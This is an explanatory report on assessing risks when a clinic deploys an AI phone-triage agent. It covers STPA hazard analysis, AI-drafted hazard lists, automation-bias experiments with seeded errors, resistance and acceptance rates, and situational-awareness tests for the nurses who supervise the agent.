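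People also act on the feedback they get. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so pilots kept pressing the pedals. The best remedy was to change the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

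An STPA analysis has four steps, and the clinic can work through all of them on a whiteboard.

The clinic first names the possible losses. A loss is anything that the people concerned find unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for assuring the ethics of AI systems, gives loss of fairness and reputation as examples, and slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, include failed missions. This definition is broader than that of harm in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and it covers a nurse's burnout or a clinic that can no longer assess its own patients. The clinic then describes the hazards, which are states in which a loss has not yet happened but could. For example, a patient has an early infection but is marked "no concern", and nobody plans to check again. A loss may still be avoided if a nurse rings the patient tomorrow.

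The analysis includes a diagram of who controls and informs whom. The manager sets the nurses' rota and decides which symptoms make the agent pass a call to the nurses. The supplier updates the agent. The agent questions the patient and chooses what reaches the nurses' queue, and the nurses ring patients back or book appointments. Information flows back from the patient's answers to the agent's summary, then to the nurse, and finally to the manager as a monthly count of calls.

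The drawing is missing a line because nobody tells the nurses how a patient fared after a "no concern" mark. A patient whose eye gets worse may go straight to the hospital, which has no routine for telling the clinic. The nurses, in much the same position as the pilots whose simulator didn't dip, will tend to believe that the marks are right because they rarely hear of one that was wrong.

The analyst **lists the unsafe actions** by considering four ways each action on the drawing could be unsafe. The table shows this for one action, a nurse ringing a patient back.

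| How the action could be unsafe | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The nurse does not ring a patient with an early infection |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The nurse trusts a wrong summary, rings the patient and advises stopping the eye drops |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The nurse rings on Monday about pain that the patient reported on Friday |
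| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse asks about the pain in the summary and hangs up before asking about vision |

The second and fourth rows are easy to overlook when discussing whether nurses will check the agent's work. In both cases the nurse did check by ringing the patient, but kept the conversation to what the summary covered.

The analysis should identify the possible causes of an error, because each needs a different remedy. The nurse who does not ring may believe that the agent passes on anything serious. The summary may have turned "it hurts when I look at the light" into "some discomfort". Or she may have doubts but no time, because the manager based the rota on the 80 calls that the agent passes on and forgot the 320 summaries. The respective remedies are to tell nurses about past mistakes, quote patients' own words and change the rota. An analysis that stopped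 at "nurse error" would probably have led to more training, which would fix none of these causes.

This last step is the hardest. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of doing it, partly because beginners may get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Since one of the method's developers saw a need for this, an assessor should probably ask any team how it decided that its list of causes was complete.

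Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Their handbook deliberately leaves out references, apart from pointing readers to workshop presentations. The claim is plausible for failures caused by software and by interactions between parts, which the older methods were not designed to find, but it is less relevant to burnout or lost skills.

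STPA also covers only what the analyst includes in the system diagram. Three of the 22 York projects used it, but according to Preston and colleagues, only ASSIST applied a method to understand the wider work system. If the clinic's diagram showed only the agent and a nurse, the analysis would not cover the rota.

### Examining each exchange between person and machine

Another method starts from the messages that pass between a person and a machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) treats each side as repeating a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The analyst draws both loops and marks each point where one side passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst works through a general list of failures, adapted to the system, and traces the causes and effects of each one.

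Half of the list concerns the machine's output. The analyst asks whether the output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gets the same answer, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how well it handles unusual cases. The other half concerns whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, uses it wrongly, abuses it or ignores it.

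One example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It was inspired by a real incident in 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller can't understand a recommendation quickly enough. If this happens often, some controllers may rely on the system too little and stop looking at its recommendations, while others may rely on it too much and follow recommendations they don't understand.

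At the clinic, the method can help answer questions that STPA leaves to the analyst's imagination. Does a patient who says "a bit sore" get a "no concern" mark when one who says "sore" gets a nurse? Would the agent give the same mark if it heard the same call twice? Does the summary show when the agent was unsure what the patient said? A supplier can answer these questions with a few days of testing, and the clinic can use the answers to identify where nurses need to check most carefully.

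The method is weaker on hazards that are not contained in a message. Nurses who never make a routine call lose skill even if every summary is perfect, and the nurse and the agent never exchange the rota. Larwood and colleagues say their method is not exhaustive and does not replace established work on human factors and system safety. They illustrate it with one invented case and report no trial, so the clinic should use it after STPA, on the two or three exchanges that matter most.

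### What will have changed after a year?

An analysis done before deployment tends to describe the first day of use, when the nurses have years of practice at phone calls, are curious about the agent, and read its summaries with some suspicion. All of this may change. Ahmed and colleagues point out that lost skills and shifts in trust may take months or years to appear, while most research consists of short laboratory studies. The government toolkit includes advice to think about longer-term effects, but a team is more likely to do so if it has to describe the effects it expects by a particular date.

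The clinic could therefore ask everyone in the room what will have changed after a year of use, and redraw the control diagram for that date. Some nurses will have left, and their replacements will never have made a routine call. The supplier will have updated the agent, perhaps several times, and patients will have learned which words get them a nurse.

Habits will have changed too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a year the nurses spend thirty seconds on each "no concern" summary instead of two minutes. The weekly review now takes under three hours instead of nearly eleven, and the manager has given the eight hours saved to another clinic. If the nurses then discover a serious mistake, they can't go back to careful reading, as they could have at the start, because the rota no longer leaves time for it.

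Nobody can predict such changes with much confidence, but they are worth writing down because each one suggests something to check later, such as the average time a summary stays open on a nurse's screen. Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter of their handbook to such signs, which they call leading indicators.

### The clinic's hazards

The table shows the whole procedure applied to three hazards, one each for the nurse, the clinic and the public. The questions are shortened from the government toolkit, and everything else in the table is invented.

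| Step | The nurse | The clinic | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the work | Routine calls give nurses a rest between worrying ones | New nurses learn phone assessment by making routine calls | Patients who can't reach a nurse go to the emergency department |
| Ask a question | Could the tool leave people with too many demanding tasks? | Could the tool erode skills that people should keep? | Could less access to people have bad consequences? |
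| State the hazard | Nurses deal with worrying calls all day | No nurse on duty can assess an eye by phone | The agent sends patients to hospital who only need a nurse |
| Name the loss | A nurse burns out | The clinic can't follow up its patients if the agent fails | Other people wait longer for emergency care, and some come to harm |
| Draw control and information | The manager sets the rota but sees only the number of calls | The head of nursing plans training but gets no news of skills | The clinic approves the agent's advice but hears nothing from the hospital |
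| Find the unsafe action | The manager does not schedule any easier work | The head of nursing stops practice calls too soon | The agent gives emergency advice when it isn't needed |
| Find a cause | The manager thinks that fewer calls mean less work | The agent works well, so practice looks like a waste of time | The supplier chose a cautious rule, and nobody counts needless visits |
| Look ahead a year | Two nurses have left, and the rest take more hard calls | Half the nurses have never made a routine call | Patients go to hospital without waiting for the agent's call |

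In all three columns, somebody makes a reasonable decision without information that would change it. The manager could ask nurses how hard their calls are, and the head of nursing could test them on a few practice calls. Getting the information from the hospital is harder, because the clinic can ask it to report needless visits but can't require it to. This hazard still belongs in the clinic's safety case, since the clinic approves the advice that causes the visits and the delay may hurt particular people.

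### How the search goes wrong

A team can follow all of these steps and still end up with the wrong list, partly because risks are hard to rank. Government Communications concedes that it is hard to anticipate how likely or how serious a risk will be, and it kept revising its own estimates. In the clinic example, which uses invented figures, the agent wrongly marks one patient a week "no concern", or 52 a year. The clinic would expect about five undetected problems a year if it guessed that nurses would miss one in ten of these patients, and 26 if it guessed half. It has no evidence for either guess before the agent starts work, but the choice may determine whether the hazard makes the shortlist.

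Ranking by likelihood especially underrates slow hazards, which look unlikely because they won't happen soon. The clinic could rank by severity alone at first and add likelihood once a pilot has supplied some evidence. It should also keep a record of the hazards it drops, with the reason for dropping each one and any observation that would bring it back. If the Assist team had discarded the 70 or so risks it did not prioritise, it would have had more difficulty noticing that one of them was coming true.

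Another weakness is the choice of participants. Government Communications lists thirteen roles in the Assist working group, from data scientists to a delivery manager. Only the communications experts had jobs like those of the tool's users, although the team also surveyed and interviewed users. Interviews help, but the people interviewed do not decide which risks stay on the list. At the clinic, the nurse who reads summaries on Friday afternoons should be present when the group ranks the risks. She may not speak freely if the manager who wrote the rota is there too, so the clinic might hold one session without managers.

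A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that the lists of questions find the hazards that matter. Government Communications describes how it developed and used its categories, but reports no comparison with a team that worked without them. The questions helped to produce over 100 candidate risks, yet new risks emerged later that the team thought worth adding. A proper test would give the same project to several teams, some with the list and some without, and check after a year or two which of them had foreseen what went wrong. Until someone does this, an assessor should treat a completed list as evidence that a team looked for hazards, but not that it found all the important ones.

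### When an AI writes the first draft

Hazard analysis takes time, and a language model can draft a list of hazards in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) warns that the draft may narrow what people think of, and describes four ways this could happen. The draft frames the analysis, so engineers find it harder to think of hazards that don't fit. They spend their time checking the listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones. If they do find a hazard that the AI missed, they doubt themselves. Managers who have seen how fast the AI works also allow less time for the analysis.

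Siddique then puts numbers on these effects, supposing that an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. He assumes that an engineer who starts from the AI's draft can still think of 80% of the possible hazards, has 30% of the effort left for an independent search, and keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacks. Multiplying these (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) gives about 0.17. He also assumes that managers cut the available time to 60%. The engineer then finds only about 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, which raises the total from 65% to 68%, well below the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

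Siddique acknowledges that these results are theoretical. Nobody has measured the numbers in safety engineering, and he calls for experiments that would. Multiplying them assumes that the effects are separate, but "can't think of other hazards" and "has no time to look for them" may partly describe the same loss. He also states that the AI would have to find at least 74% of the hazards for this arrangement to do no harm, but his formula gives about 84%.

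He compares this arrangement with two others that should work better. If people and the AI work separately and combine their lists at the end, his formula gives 88%. If a person makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, it gives 90%. But the 88% figure assumes three people. With one person, the same formula gives 84%, slightly less than that person would find alone. That can't be right, because adding a second list never removes anything from the first. The figures therefore can't be used to rank these two arrangements, but there is still a sound reason to prefer either of them to an AI draft, because people can't be influenced by a draft they haven't read.

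Two studies that Siddique cites measured parts of the problem. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA needed correction by experts. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Because the first study concerns the quality of an old model's draft and the second concerns reliance on AI in tasks other than finding hazards, neither shows that engineers who start from a draft overlook more. Newer models probably write better drafts, which would leave fewer gaps but might also make readers less inclined to look for them.

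*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for using an imperfect AI. If a person finds 80% of the hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 6% of the hazards (0.2 × 0.3), so together they find 94%. This is also a projection, and the mistakes may not be independent, since an AI trained on published safety analyses is likely to overlook what engineers usually overlook. Siddique expects independence to disappear if the engineer reads the AI's list first. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the first assumes that the person and the AI work separately, and Siddique warns about what happens when they don't.

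A different approach is to change how the AI behaves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) sets out instructions for an AI that helps with STPA. After each part of the analysis, the AI has to ask the engineer what to add, remove or explain, and suggest areas where it may have missed something. This should make engineers less passive, but they answer after reading the AI's list, and the AI can't point them to a gap it hasn't identified.

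The clinic's easiest precaution is to have nurses and patients list the hazards before anyone opens the AI tool. The AI can then look for gaps, put the entries into a common format and check them against the standards. The clinic should also record who proposed each hazard and when. Siddique notes that an assessor can't tell from a finished table whether people thought it through or merely approved it, but a dated list in the nurses' own words would let the assessor tell.

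## Testing whether people rely on the machine too much

Before the agent started work, the clinic could only guess whether its nurses would overlook a tenth of the agent's wrong "no concern" marks or half of them. It can measure the share by planting wrong marks in a set of calls and counting how many the nurses accept. Researchers have run many such experiments, mostly on members of the public but also on doctors.

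### Trust, reliance and checking

Asking the nurses how much they trust the agent would be easier, but the clinic would learn little about what they do. Trust is an attitude, an expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and it can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. A nurse who distrusts the agent may still accept its marks because she has no time to do anything else. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that people's ratings of their trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they rely on a system appropriately.

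People show automation bias when they follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a nurse might tell a patient to stop the eye drops because a summary wrongly recommends it, or approve a "no concern" mark that is wrong. The second mistake is probably more common at the clinic, since the agent marks four calls in five "no concern".

Complacency means checking too little, as when a nurse approves a batch of summaries without opening them. It often does no visible damage, because patients do just as well if every mark in the batch happens to be right. The clinic therefore can't detect complacency from results alone, and it can't observe the nurse's state of mind. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) treats trust and complacency as "hidden states", many of which are hard to define precisely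 or measure directly. The clinic can, however, record whether a nurse opened the summary, how long she kept it open and whether she replayed the call.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Ahmed and colleagues note that people may reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. A nurse who has caught one alarming mistake might start phoning all 320 "no concern" patients and so reach the urgent ones late. A test that measures only over-reliance would not detect this problem.

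### Why people stop checking

Not checking usually does no harm. A nurse who carefully reads all 320 "no concern" summaries finds at most one mistake a week, and if she skims them instead, she rarely hears about a mistake she missed.

Raees and Papangelis say people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. People over-rely less when a mistake would be embarrassing, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A nurse can read a summary in two minutes, but replaying the call takes longer, and ringing the patient takes longer still. Time pressure makes these checks harder to justify, and employers largely decide how much time nurses have. A nurse who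 has lost the skill of phone assessment may also miss an error even after checking.

Fluent wording is another likely cause of over-reliance, though there is less evidence for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests that assured language may plausibly convey more confidence than the output deserves, but it found no studies that tested this directly.

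### Seeding errors

The clinic collects recorded calls for which it knows the right answer, perhaps because a surgeon examined the patient soon afterwards. It includes some calls that the agent marked wrongly. If there are too few, the clinic changes some right marks to wrong ones, though real mistakes are better because an invented one may be too obvious. Each nurse listens to a call and writes down her own judgement, then sees the agent's mark and summary and gives a final answer.

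Researchers need a person's first answer, given before seeing the machine's, because a nurse who agrees with the machine when it is right may have followed it or may have already thought the same. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes access to this first answer also because it lets researchers compare the team with the person alone, the machine alone, and the best result possible from combining the two.

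In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that use both answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets them out as fractions, which in plain words are:

- acceptance rate (relative AI reliance): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer
- resistance rate (relative self-reliance): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer

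Here are invented results for one nurse who judged 50 calls.

| Nurse's first answer | Agent's mark | Calls | Nurse right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her acceptance rate is 80% (8 of 10) and her resistance rate is 60% (9 of 15). She got 35 calls right before she saw the marks and 37 right afterwards, so her accuracy rose from 70% to 74%. A clinic that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the agent had helped and miss the six right answers she gave up. Yet accuracy was the measure Raees and Papangelis found most often, in 16 of their 22 experiments.

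Other common measures have similar limitations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", or how often people change their answer to match the advice. The nurse disagreed with the agent 25 times and switched to its answer 14 times, so her switch fraction was 56%, but that figure combines eight good switches with six bad ones.

An older measure of over-reliance ignores the first answer and counts every case in which both the advice and the final answer were wrong. By that measure, the nurse over-relied on 11 of the 20 wrong marks, or 55%, but she would have got five of those calls wrong without the agent. The older figure is still useful to an assessor, because all 11 patients would have gone without the right care. The resistance rate isolates the errors that the agent caused, which the clinic might reduce by changing how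 nurses use the agent.

Fifteen chances to resist wrong advice are too few for a firm conclusion about one nurse, because her true rate of resisting it could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. The clinic also has to make sure that a nurse could have spotted each mistake. If a summary leaves out the patient's pain and the nurse has no access to the recording, even a careful nurse will approve it, and the clinic would need to improve the summary rather than make nurses more suspicious.

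### From resistance to missed problems

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* calculates that if a person misses 20% of problems and a machine misses 30%, together they miss only 6%. This holds if the person checks every case as carefully as before and the two make unrelated mistakes.

Now suppose the person accepts half of the machine's "clear" reports without checking them. Of every 100 problems, the machine misses 30. The person lets 15 of those through unchecked, checks the other 15 and misses three. The team therefore misses 18 problems in 100, three times as many as with full checking and only slightly fewer than the person would have missed alone.

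If the person accepts a share *a* of the "clear" results unchecked, the team's miss rate is 0.3 × (*a* + 0.2 × (1 − *a*)) = 0.06 + 0.24*a*. When *a* is above about 58%, this exceeds the person's own miss rate of 20%, and the person would do better without the machine. Someone who never checks misses exactly what the machine misses, so over-reliance can make a team worse than the person alone only if the machine misses more than the person does.

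The resistance rate is the missing number. On these assumptions, a person who accepts 58% of wrong "clear" results has a resistance rate of 42%, and anyone with a lower rate would do better alone. At the nurse's 60%, the team would miss just under 16%.

The calculation assumes that the person acts on every problem the machine flags, checks cases as well as they did before they had the machine, and doesn't skip harder cases more often than easier ones. If the person dismisses one in ten correct warnings, the team misses another seven problems in every 100, so under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance.

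The most doubtful assumption is that the nurse's and the agent's mistakes are unrelated, because a faint symptom or a bad phone line makes a call hard for both. Suppose the person still misses 20% of all problems, but misses half of the problems that the machine misses. Then the team misses 15% even if the person does every check, and it does worse than the person alone if the person skips more than a third of the checks.

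*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, published in February 2026, attributes the benefit of pairing people with AI to "weakly correlated" errors, but its table multiplies the two miss rates, which is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. The calculation also omits two points that the paper acknowledges: the benefit depends on people acting on the AI's prompts, and uncritical deference is the most dangerous case.

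In the paper's most striking example, a tired researcher on a night shift misses half of all hazards. With an AI that misses 30%, the table puts the team's misses at 15%. But a tired person is likely to skip checks. If the researcher accepts half of the AI's "clear" results unchecked, the team misses 22.5%, and with no checking it misses 30%. Both rates are still well below the 50% the researcher would miss alone. The paper is right that an imperfect AI can make tired people safer, but the benefit is smaller than its table suggests if they skip checks.

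### What experiments have found

In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but were actually simulated. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

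Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable with or without the AI. Each percentage comes from 30 ratings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, particularly given the mammography result.

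Later experiments used real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

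If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on each of those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be help that the physicians did not get, rather than harm from being misled. It also had no untrained group, so although it shows that the course did not prevent automation bias, it does not show whether the course reduced it. The published comparison is between groups, so it does not give a resistance rate.

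Xu and colleagues tested people with and without AI in a larger study of skin disease, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. The AI came with one of several kinds of explanation, or with none.

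| | No explanation | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

People gained 7.7 points overall with the language model's explanations because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have done better without it. The study is also relevant to the question of fluent wording, although it compared explanations with other explanations or with none, rather than fluent with clumsy wording. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to the model may have made it sound more confident.

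Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a disease from a photograph. Wrong advice had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the result is weak support for it because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Each physician saw two or three wrong suggestions, so most had no right answer to give up. Medical students deferred more on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

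Explanations seem to do more to get people to accept advice than to help them reject it when it is wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected how often people accepted right advice but had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same. People correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The clinic therefore has no good reason to expect longer explanations from the agent to help nurses catch its mistakes.

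A general warning may not prevent over-reliance either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a newer trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which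 one worked. The traffic light is also another machine output to rely on, and it may be green when all the models make the same mistake.

### What seeded tests miss

A before-and-after test makes the nurse judge each call before she sees the agent's mark, but in her ordinary work she sees the mark first. Xu and colleagues tried both orders and found that the share of people who were right only when the AI was right was higher if the AI's answer came first. Among physicians who got language-model explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points. That is only three or four people, since each of the study's eight groups had about 19 physicians, and the smaller rise among the public was not statistically significant. Still, the clinic should have some nurses judge the calls with the mark showing and others judge the same calls without it. The clinic can't measure each nurse's resistance rate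 in these groups, but it learns how nurses perform in the order they will actually use.

A nurse who knows she is being scored will probably read more carefully than she does in her routine work, but knowing that no patient will suffer if she is wrong could make her less careful. The clinic can't tell in advance which effect will be stronger. Most published experiments don't help to predict this, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

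Wrong advice is also far more common in tests than at work. The advice was wrong in half of the cases in the physician trials and for 30% of the later mammograms, but at the clinic only one "no concern" mark in 320 is wrong. Test participants who see several mistakes within an hour have more reason to stay alert than the nurses do.

Some evidence from breast screening suggests that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms that contained many more cancers than usual. Without AI, they caught a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but raised more false alarms. With AI, their average time per examination fell from 21 seconds to 13, and they caught slightly fewer cancers. The study looked at the rarity of cancer rather than of wrong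 advice, but a nurse looking for one bad mark among hundreds is in a similar position.

The clinic can't solve this by making its test realistic, because at one wrong mark in 320 it would need 4,800 summaries to give nurses 15 wrong marks to find. Instead, it could add five summaries of invented patients, each with one wrong mark, to the nurses' ordinary queue every week, after telling the nurses that it will do so but not when. As soon as a nurse approved or questioned one of these summaries, the system would tell her that the patient was invented, so that she didn't spend more time on it. After twelve weeks the clinic would have results for 60 planted mistakes, all reviewed under normal time pressure. Wrong marks would still be about six times as common as in normal work, but far rarer than in any of the experiments on wrong advice.

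## Testing for loss of situational awareness

The clinic has to test a nurse's situational awareness to find out whether she knows what is going on when the agent hands her a patient who is already on the line. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Planted mistakes don't test this, because they only show whether she accepts a wrong mark.

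### Three ways to lose track

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situational awareness into three levels, called perception, comprehension and projection, and a nurse can fail at each one separately. Suppose a patient tells the agent on Monday that her eye has hurt since Sunday and that her sight is getting foggier. The agent offers her a routine appointment on Thursday, then passes the call to a nurse.

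If the nurse's screen shows only "appointment query", she doesn't know about the pain, and this is a failure of perception. If the screen lists both symptoms but she takes them for ordinary soreness after surgery, the failure is one of comprehension. She may also recognise a possible infection and tell the patient to come in today, but not foresee that the agent will automatically text a confirmation of Thursday's appointment, which the patient may then follow. The clinic could prevent the first failure with a better screen and the second with training, but to prevent the third it has to show nurses what the agent is about to do.

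A nurse can lose situational awareness without trusting the agent. A nurse who thinks the agent is useless might ignore its summary and start the conversation again. She asks about pain and vision, but doesn't know that the agent has already told the patient to stop her eye drops, so she never corrects that advice. She would do very well in a test of resisting wrong marks, despite missing this part of the call. Conversely, a nurse who has followed every word of a call sometimes accepts a wrong mark because she is in a hurry.

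### How supervising a machine weakens awareness

The usual starting point is *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), in which Endsley and Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the system failed, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, a nurse who listens to the agent asking questions can let the answers go by, because she doesn't have to remember them to choose the next question, as she would if she were asking.

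Supervisors also get less feedback. A nurse on the phone hears a patient hesitate before saying "fine", but the agent's summary may contain only the word "fine". People also find it hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One of them scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

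Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to see what the machine is doing or why. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an AI agent as it used websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's actions but not its reasons, and people focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They still avoided more of the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, so a good result does not prove good awareness. Predicting the machine's next step is even harder. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers use an agent's plan as a shortcut, treating it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

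Such a gap may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, in which 87 people died. Slides by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list the crash as a possible error of mode awareness, meaning that the crew may have lost track of which setting the automation was in. They may have intended a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which the autopilot then followed. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended.

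The word "possible" is justified because an investigator can compare an aircraft's settings with its planned approach, but can't ask a dead crew what they believed. Simulator testing avoids this problem because the tester can question the crew.

### Freezing the scene and asking

The best-known question-based test of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions that have a correct answer. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of people working with a robot, experimenters blanked the participant's augmented-reality display, paused the robot and told the participant to stand still. They then asked three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot.

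The timing and content of the questions affect how well the answers measure situational awareness. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) divided a 24-minute flight simulation into twelve parts of random length, between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes, so that participants could not predict when it would next freeze for questions. By contrast, in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), players of a game answered questions every minute about where they and their AI teammate were and how much health each had left. Players who know when the questions are coming can memorise the answers just beforehand, and these questions mostly test perception. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 participants each supervised two ground robots in a simulation that paused five times per trial for questions on all three levels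 of situational awareness: what they perceived, what it meant and what would happen next.

The clinic could do the same with an actor playing the patient who rang on Monday. The tester would let the agent hand the call to the nurse, wait twenty seconds, blank the nurse's screen and ask the nurse one question for each level of situational awareness.

| Level | Question for the nurse | Correct answer in this invented call |
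|---|---|---|
| Perception | What has the patient told the agent about her eye? | It has hurt since Sunday and her sight is getting foggier |
| Comprehension | What is the most serious problem this could be? | An infection, which a doctor should look at today |
| Projection | If you hung up now, what would the agent do next? | Text her to confirm Thursday's appointment |

A surgeon should agree on the correct answers before the test, especially the answer to the second question. The questions need to vary from call to call, because a nurse who has been asked about the agent's next step will start looking for it. Nobody can pause a real patient's care to ask questions, so SAGAT can only measure what nurses know in a simulation.

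### Ratings, eye movements and takeovers

Self-ratings are easier to collect and can also be used after real calls. Researchers often use the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire about how aware people felt. *FleetScape* (2026) tested drone pilots supervising a fleet, using SAGAT questions during the flights and SART questions afterwards. The two methods can give different results, because a nurse who never learned about the eye drops has no reason to rate her awareness as low.

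Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence. In their experiment, 36 people each did six programming tasks with a coding agent, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the standard checks didn't catch. People who failed to fix a hidden defect rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they gave a rating (79%). Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The clinic could therefore learn something from changes in one nurse's ratings, but it shouldn't use ratings to compare nurses.

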